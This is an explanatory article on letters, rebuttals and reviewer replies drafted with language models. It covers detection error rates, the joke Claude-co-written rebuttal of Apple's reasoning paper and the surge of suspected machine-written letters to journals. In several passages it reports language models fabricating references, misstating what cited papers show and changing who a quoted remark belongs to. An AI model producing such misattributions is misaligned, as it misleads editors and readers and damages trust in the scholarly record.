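# Rebuttals and Responses Written with Language Models, and the Problem of Detecting Them

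## What counts as an LLM-drafted rebuttal, report or reply?

A language model (LLM) is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text by predicting likely continuations. People now use these programs to write objections to other people's published work. In an early experiment, described in *Letters generated by ChatGPT* (2024), the Japanese obstetrician Shigeki Matsubara gave ChatGPT one of his own articles and asked for a letter to the editor disagreeing with it. The letter identified the point that Matsubara himself considered the article's weakness. He then had ChatGPT translate the article from English into French, Spanish and finally German, and asked for an objection to the German version. This letter was also reasonable. Matsubara concluded that a person may be able to dispute a paper without understanding it or even knowing its language.

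A rebuttal is a text that disputes a specific published claim or answers a specific criticism. It is LLM-drafted when a language model composed most of its sentences, whoever supplied the ideas. Matsubara was running a declared test on his own work, but other people send LLM-drafted letters to journals in earnest, and companies and executives publish reports and replies drafted the same way.

### The kinds of text

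The most established forms of rebuttal are found in scientific journals. After a paper appears, a reader can send the editor a short letter, which the journal may print, sometimes beside a response from the paper's authors. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* (Pandey, 2026, *World Journal of Surgical Oncology*) says that readers use these letters to expose flaws in method and to add clinical experience. Letters are also the most common form of criticism after publication. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* examined 58 critiques of 39 articles and counted 44 letters, 13 web comments and one commentary.

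A published comment is much like a letter to the editor, but its title names the paper it addresses. *Comment on “a novel parameter for risk stratification”* (Sarıoğlu and Yiğit, 2026) questions how to interpret a blood-test ratio in heart patients, and it begins "Dear Editor". The criticized authors may then publish a response, as Berger, Alphonse and colleagues did in *Response to Khodamoradi*.

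Letters to the editor follow conventions. *Embracing Letters to the Editor* sorted 40 letters from one obstetrics journal into 20 that disagreed with a paper, 10 that agreed and 10 that added something to it. Of the letters that disagreed, five attacked the methods, mainly for selection bias or wrong statistics, fifteen attacked the analysis or interpretation, and none questioned whether the study had been worth doing.

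The author's reply to reviewers comes earlier, before a journal or conference accepts the paper. Other researchers write reports on the paper, and the authors answer them point by point, often in a document that only the editor and the reviewers read.

Outside science, the forms are looser. A company report presents a firm's findings about its product, market or conduct, and may answer an outside critic. Independent referees usually don't review it before publication. An executive's public reply is a post, open letter or statement that answers criticism under the executive's name. Speechwriters and press officers wrote such replies long before language models existed, so readers expect different things from them than from a letter in a medical journal.

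### How a model drafts an objection

A person types a prompt, for example "write a letter disagreeing with this paper", and pastes in the paper or only its abstract. The model calculates how probable each possible next word or fragment of a word is, given all the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the letter is complete. Its probabilities come from training on a vast body of writing, which includes a great deal of scientific criticism, and from further training in following instructions.

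Conventional writing is easy to continue. After the words "a limitation of this study is", a phrase about sample size is likely whatever the study was. Pandey lists the stock complaints of machine-made letters: poor model fit, wide confidence intervals, and the absence of propensity-score matching, which pairs treated patients with similar untreated ones. Each is a real fault in some studies, so the complaint sounds plausible before anyone has checked whether it applies.

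Examining a paper is separate work from writing a criticism of it. Showing that a sample is too small requires calculating how large an effect it could have revealed, and showing that a paper omits an earlier study requires checking its reference list. Current models can do part of this work when they have the full document and the right tools, and Sarıoğlu and Yiğit state that they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find literature on methods. But a model asked for a letter can write one without doing any of these checks, and the wording of a criticism may not show whether it is based on a calculation.

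The prompt can also determine whether a letter agrees or disagrees with a paper. Matsubara (2026), in *Can artificial intelligence create human touch in medical writing?*, examined whether ChatGPT could supply fitting anecdotes and proverbs, and finally had ChatGPT-5 write one letter agreeing with the manuscript and one disagreeing. He printed both in a supplement, *ChatGPT-5-generated Letters (agreement and disagreement)*. The agreeing letter calls the work "a highly thought-provoking study". The disagreeing letter recommends such discussions for essays or literary criticism and includes the proverb "Fine words butter no parsnips." Matsubara had suggested points for each side, so the opinions were partly his own, but he reports that single-sentence prompts also produced letters of both kinds.

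An objection written by a model can still be correct. A paper's text often contains evidence of its weaknesses, and a model given the text can find it. The same process can also produce a fabricated citation, a reference to a nonexistent work that the model generated and the writer left in. The integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik described this habit in the 2024 Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing*.

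### Four degrees of involvement

What a person gives the model is a good guide to how much of the resulting text is theirs. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on five levels of LLM involvement, defined largely by what the person gave the model. For example, a hypothetical critic of a drug trial might type: "The authors says the drug lower blood presure, but 31 of 80 patients quit and the analysis leave them out."

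In **spelling correction**, the critic chooses every word and the model fixes only the errors in the sentence, which then reads, "The authors say the drug lowers blood pressure, but 31 of 80 patients quit and the analysis leaves them out."

**Polishing.** The model rewords the same sentence for grammar, flow and clarity: "Although the authors report that the drug lowers blood pressure, their analysis omits the 31 of 80 patients who left the trial." The claim and the evidence in the polished text are still the critic's.

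In **expansion**, the critic gives the model a note, such as "31 of 80 quit, left out", and asks for a full objection. The model writes: "The exclusion of 31 of 80 participants raises serious concerns about attrition bias, as those who withdrew may have experienced side effects, and an intention-to-treat analysis would have provided a more robust estimate." The critic noticed the missing patients, but the model added why they matter and the remedy, an analysis that keeps every patient in the group to which the trial assigned them. When Saha and colleagues had models expand notes into peer reviews, the notes averaged 163 words and the reviews 679.

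In **full generation**, the critic gives the model only the trial report and a request for a critique, and the model writes, "While this trial addresses an important question, its modest sample size, short follow-up and high attrition limit the generalisability of its findings." The 31 patients who quit appear only as "high attrition", in a list of limitations that would fit a great many trials, and the critic may not know that anyone quit.

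Expansion and full generation both produce LLM-drafted text. Many real documents are mixed, with human and machine writing alternating between passages or within sentences.

Expansion can alter facts as well as add reasons. Matsubara gave ChatGPT-5 five objections and seven anecdotes for a letter on whether clinic doctors should be co-authors of case reports. One anecdote was a remark by "a former editor-in-chief", but the finished letter attributes it to the letter-writer, who says "I, as a former editor-in-chief of a medical journal, once observed". Eight experienced researchers compared this letter with one Matsubara had written himself, without knowing the source of either. Five found his more appealing and three preferred ChatGPT-5's. They could not have noticed the change of speaker because they did not see the prompt.

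The hardest distinction to maintain is between polishing and the heavier degrees of LLM use. Matsubara (2025), in *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, made four versions of one letter about birth weights in rural Australia. He wrote one himself in about an hour. For another, he told ChatGPT-4 to check only "grave" errors and keep his style, and he still recognised the result as his own writing. For a third, he typed only "Edit Letter 1". ChatGPT reworked both the structure and the language, and Matsubara no longer felt that he had written it. ChatGPT generated the fourth from the paper being criticised and one viewpoint he asked it to include. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a peer review sometimes added new criticisms. Attaching the paper, omitting an instruction to preserve the content, and setting a word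 limit longer than the draft all encouraged this.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial examples. A flag is a detector's classification of a text, or part of it, as machine-written. Some detectors return a label such as "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". Others return a percentage, which may be the probability that a machine wrote the text or the share of the text that a machine wrote. Someone then has to decide how high the percentage must be to count as a flag.

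Three further terms describe how far to trust the flags. The false positive rate is the share of texts not written by a machine that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it passes as human. The base rate is the share of machine-written texts in the pile before any check. Suppose an editor has 100 letters, of which a machine wrote 20, and a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%:

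| | Flagged | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not machine-written (polished letters included) | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| All letters | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Four of the 22 flags, or 18%, are wrong. The false positive rate is only 5% because it is a share of the 80 human letters. The share of wrong flags also depends on the base rate. If a machine had written only 2 of the 100 letters, the same detector would raise about two correct flags and five wrong ones.

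A false positive rate also means little unless we know how polished texts were counted. Suppose that 10 of the 80 human letters are polished and that three of the four wrong flags fall on those ten. The rate is then 5% overall, 30% among polished letters, and about 1.4% (1 in 70) among letters that no model touched, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully quote different rates for the same detector.

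Matsubara ran his four versions through five free detectors. All five gave 0% to the letter he wrote and to the lightly corrected one. The heavily edited letter scored between 89% and 100%, and the generated letter between 60% and 100%. Quillbot and Scribbr rated the heavily edited letter, which began as Matsubara's own draft, as more machine-like than the one ChatGPT generated from the paper. Those two detectors returned identical figures on every letter, so they may not be independent. The experiment used one author, one letter and a single run of each test, so it cannot yield an error rate, but it shows that a bare request to "edit" can make a person's argument look wholly machine-written.

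### Authorship, permission and correctness

Even a correct flag shows only who composed the words. Public disputes tend to confuse this with whether the writer disclosed the machine's help and was allowed to use it, and with whether the argument is right.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "authorship". *From prohibition to integration*, an article defending the use of language models in scientific writing, argues that researchers who define the problem, evaluate the evidence and shape the argument remain the authors whatever tool produced the text. This position concerns credit and responsibility, so one can accept it and still hold that a machine composed every sentence.

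Conferences and journals differ in what use of language models they permit. Saha and colleagues distinguish conferences that forbid reviewers any use of a language model from those that allow it for paraphrasing and grammar but not for content, so the same polished review can be allowed at one conference and forbidden at another. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84 journals with rules on AI. Disclosure is required by 79, and 64 allow AI tools in writing a manuscript, while only one forbids them. For generating content, 22 allow AI, 38 forbid it and 24 have no stated rule. One publisher's policy, which appears in Retraction Watch's *Medical journal publishes a letter on AI with a fake reference*, counts changes of wording and format as AI-assisted copy editing but excludes "autonomous content creation". Berger and colleagues declared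 the permitted kind of use, stating that ChatGPT had improved the grammar, readability, flow and clarity of their response and that they had reviewed the result.

Whether an argument is right depends on the evidence for it. Sarıoğlu and Yiğit ask whether the ratio of two blood proteins predicts complications any better than the two proteins do separately. Patient data can answer that, and the declared help from GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't affect the answer. Machine-written text isn't necessarily poor either. In *Can artificial intelligence generate scientific discussion that passes peer review for publication*, a model wrote the discussion and conclusion of an orthopaedic paper, and five of six expert reviewers recommended publication after revisions. None identified the use of AI. Their approval shows that specialists found the text acceptable, but not that it was correct. By contrast, Pandey cites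 a letter, which he says was AI-generated, that falsely accused malaria researchers of overlooking their own earlier work.

A letter that the medical education journal *PRiMER* received in the summer of 2025 raises three questions: whether a machine wrote it, whether its authors were honest about that, and whether its criticisms were useful. Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025) report in *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing* that the letter's authors had attested, as the journal requires, that they had not used generative AI to create it. Three detectors put its AI content at between 46% and 100%, and the authors' public profiles listed nearly 100 highly critical letters across many fields. The editors concluded that a machine had written it. The scores and the publication record support that conclusion, though neither amounts to an admission. If the editors were right, the attestation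 was false, which would be misconduct even if every criticism in the letter were sound. The letter commented on limitations that the original paper had already noted, so its criticisms could be true and still give readers nothing new.

Journals can also act against a letter without deciding any of the three. In 2026 *JAMA Oncology* and *JAMA Pediatrics* each retracted a letter by a student because he or she had falsely claimed a Ph.D., not because of the letter's content. *A student claimed to have a Ph.D. in at least eight letters*, Retraction Watch's report on the case, says the student did not respond when asked whether AI had generated the letters.

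## How did a joke rebuttal co-written by Claude pass for a refutation of Apple's reasoning paper?

In June 2025 an LLM-drafted rebuttal spread widely without appearing in a journal. It disputed a paper in which Apple researchers had reported that leading language models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Alex Lawsen, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the rebuttal with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 as a joke, but many readers took it seriously. It contained one sound objection, along with errors that a reader could have found with a calculator and a copy of Apple's paper.

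### What Apple tested

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their "thinking" at length before they answer. Models may have seen questions from popular mathematics tests during training, so the researchers used four puzzles whose size they could adjust. The later argument was mostly about two of these puzzles.

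Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of N disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length. Solving it with 7 disks takes 127 moves, with 10 takes 1,023, and with 15 takes 32,767.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. Apple used a two-seat boat for two or three pairs and a three-seat boat for larger groups.

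The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. If one move was illegal, the whole answer failed. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models the researchers examined most closely, could produce up to 64,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

On small puzzles, versions of the same models without thinking did as well or better. Thinking helped on medium puzzles, and both versions scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models solved more than half of the puzzles that need about 100 moves, but from eight disks upward Claude's thinking contained almost no correct solutions. Accuracy collapsed at roughly the same size even when the models were given the standard algorithm. The models also began to think less as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well short of the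 token limit.

Claude did worse on River Crossing. It failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models may not have memorised any larger River Crossing examples because these are scarce on the web. They acknowledged that puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning, but concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

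### The reply and its readers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a comment dated 10 June, answered Apple's paper. It looked like a short technical paper, with an abstract, numbered equations, a table and four references. The first author was "C. Opus" of Anthropic. There were hints of a joke in the acknowledgements, which thank two other language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and everyone who had spotted a "parentheses mismatch" in a previous version.

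Readers mostly missed the hints. In a 13 June post, *Research* (2025), the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World presented the comment as an attempt to debunk Apple and suggested that C. Opus "may refer to Claude Opus". On 16 June the technology site Fudzilla (2025) credited Lawsen with unpicking Apple's claims "with the surgical precision of a tax auditor on speed". The software company Arize, in an invitation to an online discussion titled *Extra Spicy Morning Paper Review*, attributed the response to "someone at Anthropic", presumably because of the affiliation printed under the first author's name.

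Lawsen then explained himself in an essay. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he called the comment a joke filled with errors and found its spread "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) quoted the essay in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* on 16 June, the same day as Fudzilla's report. In the quoted passage, Lawsen says a researcher in the field told him that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about the same quality as the comment, which he had "intended as obvious satire".

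The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that AI enthusiasts had seized on the comment to save face, and that many were still circulating it as real after the joke was known. Marcus had already defended Apple's findings, so he was describing his opponents, and nobody counted how many people believed the comment. The comment was probably also convincing because its claim about unsolvable puzzles was correct. Readers who checked that claim might then have trusted the equations.

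Whether the objections were right is a separate question, and the answer depends on what Apple did.

### The length limit on Tower of Hanoi

Opus and Lawsen claim that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves exceeded their output limit. Testing this requires an estimate of the tokens in one move, which Opus and Lawsen put at about 5. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three Pfizer researchers who also criticised Apple's paper, count about 8 in *A Comment On “The Illusion of Thinking”*, allowing for the brackets, numbers and commas in an entry such as "[1, 0, 2],". The table multiplies both figures by the number of moves. Its last column applies Opus and Lawsen's formula, which gives very different totals.

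| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | Tokens at 8 per move | Opus and Lawsen's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 635 | 1,016 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,040 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 8,184 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 32,760 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 65,528 | 335 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | 262,136 | 5.4 billion |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can write out the full list of moves for up to 13 disks at 5 tokens a move, or 12 disks at 8 tokens a move. The objection is therefore right about Apple's 15-disk tests, since no model with that limit could have written out a complete answer.

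But accuracy had collapsed at much smaller sizes. The answer for eight disks takes about 2,000 tokens, or 3% of the limit. With ten disks, Claude's first wrong move often came around move 100, roughly 800 tokens into an answer of about 8,200. Running out of tokens would explain why an answer breaks off, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning.

The objection is somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because Apple's prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. At 8 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens can hold seven complete lists for ten disks but not eight, so a model that drafted many full solutions could have run out. The token counts in Apple's paper are evidence against this, since the models were using fewer tokens near the point of collapse and were still well below the limit.

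The comment's formula for the number of tokens needed to solve N disks, 5(2^N − 1)² plus a constant, is wrong. It is based on the claim that Apple's format required the full sequence of moves "at each step", but Apple asked for the complete list once in the final answer, besides any lists in the thinking. The length of an answer therefore grows in proportion to the number of moves, not its square. Even a model that reprinted its growing list after every move would need only about half the tokens in the formula, because the list would on average be half its final length.

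Opus and Lawsen also solved their own equation incorrectly. They give the largest solvable puzzle as 7–8 disks for the models with 64,000 tokens and 8 disks for o3-mini, to which they assign 100,000. The equation yields 6.8 and 7.1, which should be rounded down to 6 and 7. By the same formula, a seven-disk solution needs 80,645 tokens, more than Claude or DeepSeek-R1 could produce, yet the reasoning models Apple tested solved most puzzles of about that size. The incorrect answer of 7–8 happened to match the size at which those models failed, so the calculation seemed to confirm the theory.

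The comment's second argument about length is that the models could have continued but chose to stop. Its evidence is a Twitter user's replication in which a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the AI evaluation group METR similarly suggested that the drop in tokens may reflect good judgment about a tedious and error-prone task. This could explain some of the unfinished answers, but the comment doesn't report how common they were or address the answers that contained illegal moves.

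Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), at the Spanish National Research Council, tested the length explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro between three and ten disks and asked for only a few moves at a time. Each request started from where the previous moves had ended, so no reply had to be long. Over ten trials at each size, the model still struggled from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they began to struggle at four disks. In most of those trials, the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal.

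Length still has some effect even when replies are short, because a solver must get every move right. Khan and colleagues point out that a model with a 99.99% chance of making each move correctly would finish a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time, and they fault Apple for not comparing its results with such a baseline. By the same reasoning, a model that completes half of its seven-disk attempts and has a constant error rate per move would complete about 25% of attempts with eight disks, 6% with nine and under 1% with ten. A steep fall between seven and ten disks therefore doesn't require a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

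Compounding error is a better objection than the token limit, though it does not explain everything. The models Apple tested sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with eight disks but failed before move 50 with fifteen. A constant error rate would give the same average run of correct moves in both cases. Opus and Lawsen calculated correctly that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake, but they dismissed the objection, arguing that models can recognise their own limits and adapt.

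### The river puzzles with no solution

The objection that held up concerns River Crossing. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but no more. Opus and Lawsen noticed that Apple had tested six or more pairs with three seats and scored every attempt as a failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues confirm this and give the general rule that a boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat with k seats can take at most 2k − 1. Apple's scores for the impossible puzzles therefore don't measure reasoning.

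The mathematics was already known, and the comment cites a 2018 paper by E. A. Efimova for it. It is less clear who connected it to Apple's experiment. The version that circulated doesn't state who contributed what, and it thanks the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, o3 and Gemini 2.5 only for "helpful comments". The objection is valid, but this evidence doesn't show that Claude discovered it.

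Opus and Lawsen went further and wrote that the models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they quote no answer in which a model did so. Calling a puzzle impossible would also be weak evidence of insight. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable puzzles, including five pairs with three seats, and in some cases it confidently declared them "logically impossible".

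Apple's most striking River Crossing result still stands when the impossible puzzles are removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get three pairs across in a two-seat boat, a puzzle that can be solved. Opus and Lawsen do not mention this failure. They refer to models failing on "5-move River Crossing problems", which misstates Apple's finding that the models made no more than about five correct moves in puzzles that needed more.

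Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the two-seat puzzles, as well as one with 100 pairs and four seats. The researchers conclude that the original failures were due to the unsolvable puzzles. This conclusion goes too far, because Gemini also solved the puzzle with three pairs and two seats that Claude had failed. Leaving out the six-pair puzzles cannot have made the three-pair puzzle easier, so the difference more likely comes from the model.

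The 100-pair result is also less impressive than it sounds. A four-seat boat holds two complete pairs, so two pairs can cross, one can return, and this can repeat for 197 crossings without separating any actor from their agent. The hardest cases for Gemini were four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, and it used the most tokens on them. This supports another point in the comment, that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. Opus and Lawsen presented this point as a correction, although Shojaee and colleagues had already reported in the Apple paper's appendix that models could succeed at long Hanoi solutions and fail at much shorter river crossings.

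### A program instead of a list

Opus and Lawsen's last major claim is that the models succeed when asked for a different kind of answer, a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but give neither the number of attempts nor the success rate, and they say in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for strong statistics. They also say they tested "the same models" as Apple, but of the four they list (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5), only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in Apple's experiments.

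The Lua result is easy to believe. A program for Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long: move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. Programmers have written it many times, and a model can reproduce it from training. In one of Apple's experiments, Shojaee and colleagues put this procedure in the prompt, so the models only needed to carry it out, and they still failed. The Lua test shows that a model can state the procedure, which does not contradict that finding. The comment does not discuss the experiment.

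A more serious version of the objection concerns what researchers ought to test. The Decoder quotes Chan asking why anyone should judge a language model on its own when products such as ChatGPT let it run code. A person who had to make 32,767 moves would also prefer to write a program. On this view, Apple measured something real but of little practical importance. Apple's researchers could reply that they wanted to know whether a model can follow a long procedure reliably, and that letting it run code would test something else.

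Khan and colleagues tested models with and without tools. Without tools, o4-mini failed every River Crossing puzzle beyond the trivial ones. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved puzzles of up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched through the possible crossings. For 20 pairs in a four-seat boat, a full search was impractical. GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented an invalid solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the crossings, detected the failure and switched to ferrying complete pairs. Khan and colleagues call the difference between a model's performance with and without tools an "agentic gap". Because these are case studies of individual conversations, they show that tools can help a model solve puzzles it would otherwise fail, but not how often.

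### What the later papers concluded

Later work supports a narrower version of Apple's paper. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that output limits did not fully explain the Hanoi failures, and that the models did struggle with long sequences of moves. Khan and colleagues accepted Apple's measurements but rejected its interpretation, attributing the collapse to the test conditions. Marcus judged Apple's conclusions "basically correct" and quoted a computational linguist who had examined the comment and called the "LLM-generated debunking" weak at best. The measured failures on solvable puzzles hold up well. The inference from those failures to "fundamental barriers" was more speculative, since it rested on a handful of models from the first half of 2025.

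Reasoning models have since become far more capable. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, and a version for a proof checker, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

Other researchers cited the comment in their papers. Khan and colleagues wrote that Lawsen's "recent findings" on token limits agreed with their own, although the two calculations contradict each other. They estimated that a 13-disk solution takes about 65,500 tokens, while Lawsen and Claude's formula gives 335 million. They also made a similar mistake, writing that a ceiling at 13 disks corresponds to the failures Apple reported, although Claude's thinking model produced almost no correct solutions with eight or more disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in a version dated 13 September 2025,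 three months after Lawsen's essay, describe the defenders of reasoning models as "spearheaded by Lawsen et al."

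## How do language models enter letters to journals and replies in peer review?

Lawsen and Claude's comment on Apple's paper spread without editorial review. That summer, medical journals were receiving critical letters that their editors suspected a language model had drafted. One reached the *New England Journal of Medicine* two days after it published a malaria paper by the physician Carlos Chaccour and the statistician Matthew Rudd. According to Science's *Letters to scientific journals surge as ‘prolific debutante’ authors likely use AI* (2025), an editor shared the letter with the two researchers. Its "robust objections" were well written, but it cited their earlier work for claims that the work did not support.

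The paper was about ivermectin, a drug that can kill mosquitoes when they bite treated people. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*, the letter faulted Chaccour for ignoring a seminal paper that supposedly showed mosquitoes become resistant to ivermectin. Chaccour had written that paper himself, and it did not show resistance. The letter also cited another of his papers as evidence that ivermectin had failed to control malaria, but that paper reported no such failure. The journal never published the letter.

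Both cited papers exist, so an editor who checked only that the references were real would have accepted them. The misreporting was discovered because the journal showed the letter to the person who wrote the cited papers. Careless people also misreport sources, so the error alone does not prove that a machine drafted the letter.

### A search through 730,000 letters

Chaccour and Rudd looked up the letter's last author, a physician in Qatar who had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025, on 58 topics. With six colleagues, they then downloaded the records of all letters to the editor in PubMed, a large index of medical research, from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 in total. In *Robot pen pals*, a preprint from November 2025, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues report that the yearly number of letters peaked three times. They attribute the 2013 peak to a change in indexing.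 The 2020 peak coincided with the pandemic, and the 2023 peak with the spread of generative AI.

To find out who was behind the last rise, they looked for authors who had been in the bottom 5% for output from 2005 to 2022 and in the top 5% from 2023 to 2025. *Science* reports nearly 8,000 such authors. This group made up 3% of the people who published letters in 2023–25 but contributed nearly 23,000 letters, 22% of the total. Their letters reached 1,930 different journals. *The Lancet* printed 175 of them, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed 122.

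The 22% is a share of all letters over the whole period. Some press accounts give shares of 6%, 12% and 22% for successive years. The two sets of figures cannot cover the same letters, because any average of 6, 12 and 22 is below 22. The share for the whole period fits the other totals. If 23,000 letters are 22% of the total, journals published about 105,000 letters in the period, or 38,000 a year, close to the average of 35,000 a year since 2005. The yearly figures may cover a narrower group of authors.

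Some reports also confusingly apply the phrase "prolific debutantes" to all 8,000 authors. Science describes a smaller group, people who published ten or more letters in the first year they published any, as the fastest-growing group of authors. Pandey puts its growth at 376%.

Chaccour and colleagues also used two measures of inequality from economics. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone writes the same number of letters and approaches 1 when one person writes nearly all of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index adds up the squares of each author's share of the letters, so a few large shares raise it quickly. Both rose sharply from 2023, although the average author's output rose only from 1.16 to 1.34 letters a year over two decades.

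The preprint attributes the surge to generative AI. That is plausible for extreme cases, such as an author who published 234 letters in 2024 after none the year before, but less certain for the 8,000 authors as a group. Together they published 23,000 letters in almost three years, or about three each, and somewhat more if members of the group wrote together. A young doctor who took up letter-writing in 2023 could easily be among them. The method also selects people whose output jumped, which happens to some people in any period. Mass production of letters also predates ChatGPT. Pandey mentions a writer who published more than 500 in one year before the AI boom.

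The team decided that running a detector on every letter would be prohibitively difficult, so it ran 81 letters by one author, the Qatari physician, through Pangram. They scored an average of 80 out of 100 for the likelihood of AI use. The physician had declared AI use in 13 of them. For comparison, the team tested 74 letters from the late 2000s by another prolific writer, chosen at random, and all of them scored zero.

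The comparison shows that Pangram does not flag letters merely because their author writes many of them. It cannot show how much of the physician's text began as a human draft, because nobody in the late 2000s could have polished a letter with ChatGPT. Matsubara's experiment with his own letter showed that a simple request to "edit" can produce scores just as high. The range of topics is better evidence that the physician didn't supply the ideas, since few people can judge research on 58 topics.

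### Why letters, and what editors have seen

Letters to journals are usually limited to 500 to 750 words, according to the website Journal Metrics. They need no new data, and journals typically do not send them out for peer review. Once printed, a letter counts as a publication. Pandey, who writes about the practices of the *World Journal of Surgical Oncology*, says that PubMed often indexes letters ambiguously, so automated searches count them as full studies. Promotion committees that count publications then reward the writer.

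Letters have this standing partly because a few of them have been very important. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, a 1961 letter to *The Lancet* from the obstetrician William McBride gave the first warning that thalidomide causes birth defects.

Chaccour told Science that the malaria paper had taken six years and $25 million in grants, while the letter criticising it may have taken minutes. The researchers still have to answer the letter, and if their answer appears later, or never, readers see only the criticism. Pandey therefore wants every journal to print each letter with the authors' response. He expects this to deter people who send generic objections, since the experts they criticise would expose them in the same issue.

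At *PRiMER*, the letter with the apparently false attestation first drew the editor's attention because it was unusually incisive. Papers have normally lost their obvious faults by publication, and letters about them tend to pick out one issue or add a perspective. This one read like an exercise in critical appraisal. The editor then ran the detectors, and the search of the authors' publication records came last. Morley and colleagues point out that all papers are flawed, so anyone can list flaws. They consider a critique valuable when it identifies a flaw that was neither obvious nor disclosed by the authors.

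*Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, edited by the surgeon Seth Leopold, received 43 letters in the first half of 2025, more than in any previous full year. An AI detector flagged 21 of them. Leopold told *Science* that the flagged letters tended to have awkward syntax and to repeat limitations the papers had already stated. He compared their paragraph structure to "a middle school essay".

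The letter *PRiMER* received stood out for its sharpness and the ones Leopold received for their clumsiness, so the quality of a letter's prose is an unreliable guide to its origin. Both editors, however, complained that the writers repeated limitations the original authors had already acknowledged.

When the detector flags a submission, Leopold's journal now asks the writer for a verifiable quotation from each cited source to support the claim. The request is useful whether or not the flag is correct. Someone who has read the sources can answer it in an afternoon, but the writer of the letter about ivermectin could not have answered it, because no sentence in Chaccour's papers says what the letter claimed. The check creates extra work for a small staff, and it would not catch a letter with accurate citations and an irrelevant argument.

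Pandey reports that in early 2025 *Neurosurgical Review* retracted 129 letters and commentaries on suspicion that their authors had mass-produced them with undeclared AI tools, and that it stopped accepting letters for a time. Such a pause also blocks letters from readers who have found real mistakes.

Pandey suggests flagging writers who have more than ten letters in their first year of letter-writing and over five times as many letters as original studies. He warns that statisticians and trainees may exceed both limits for good reasons, and says an editor should drop the concern if a letter engages closely with the full paper or offers a new analysis of its data. One of his examples of a misplaced objection is a commentary on his own work, a descriptive study he co-wrote.

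### Programs that draft authors' replies

Authors answering reviewers have a stronger reason to seek help than people who write letters, because they have to reply and have little time. A conference paper typically receives three or four reviews, all of which need answers before a deadline. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of a leading machine learning conference, to show what is at stake. After the authors replied, 75–81% of reviewers' scores stayed the same, 17–23% rose and about 1% fell. Papers whose scores rose had an acceptance rate of about 56%, against 8–12% for papers whose scores did not change. Some of that difference is due to the quality of the papers rather than the replies.

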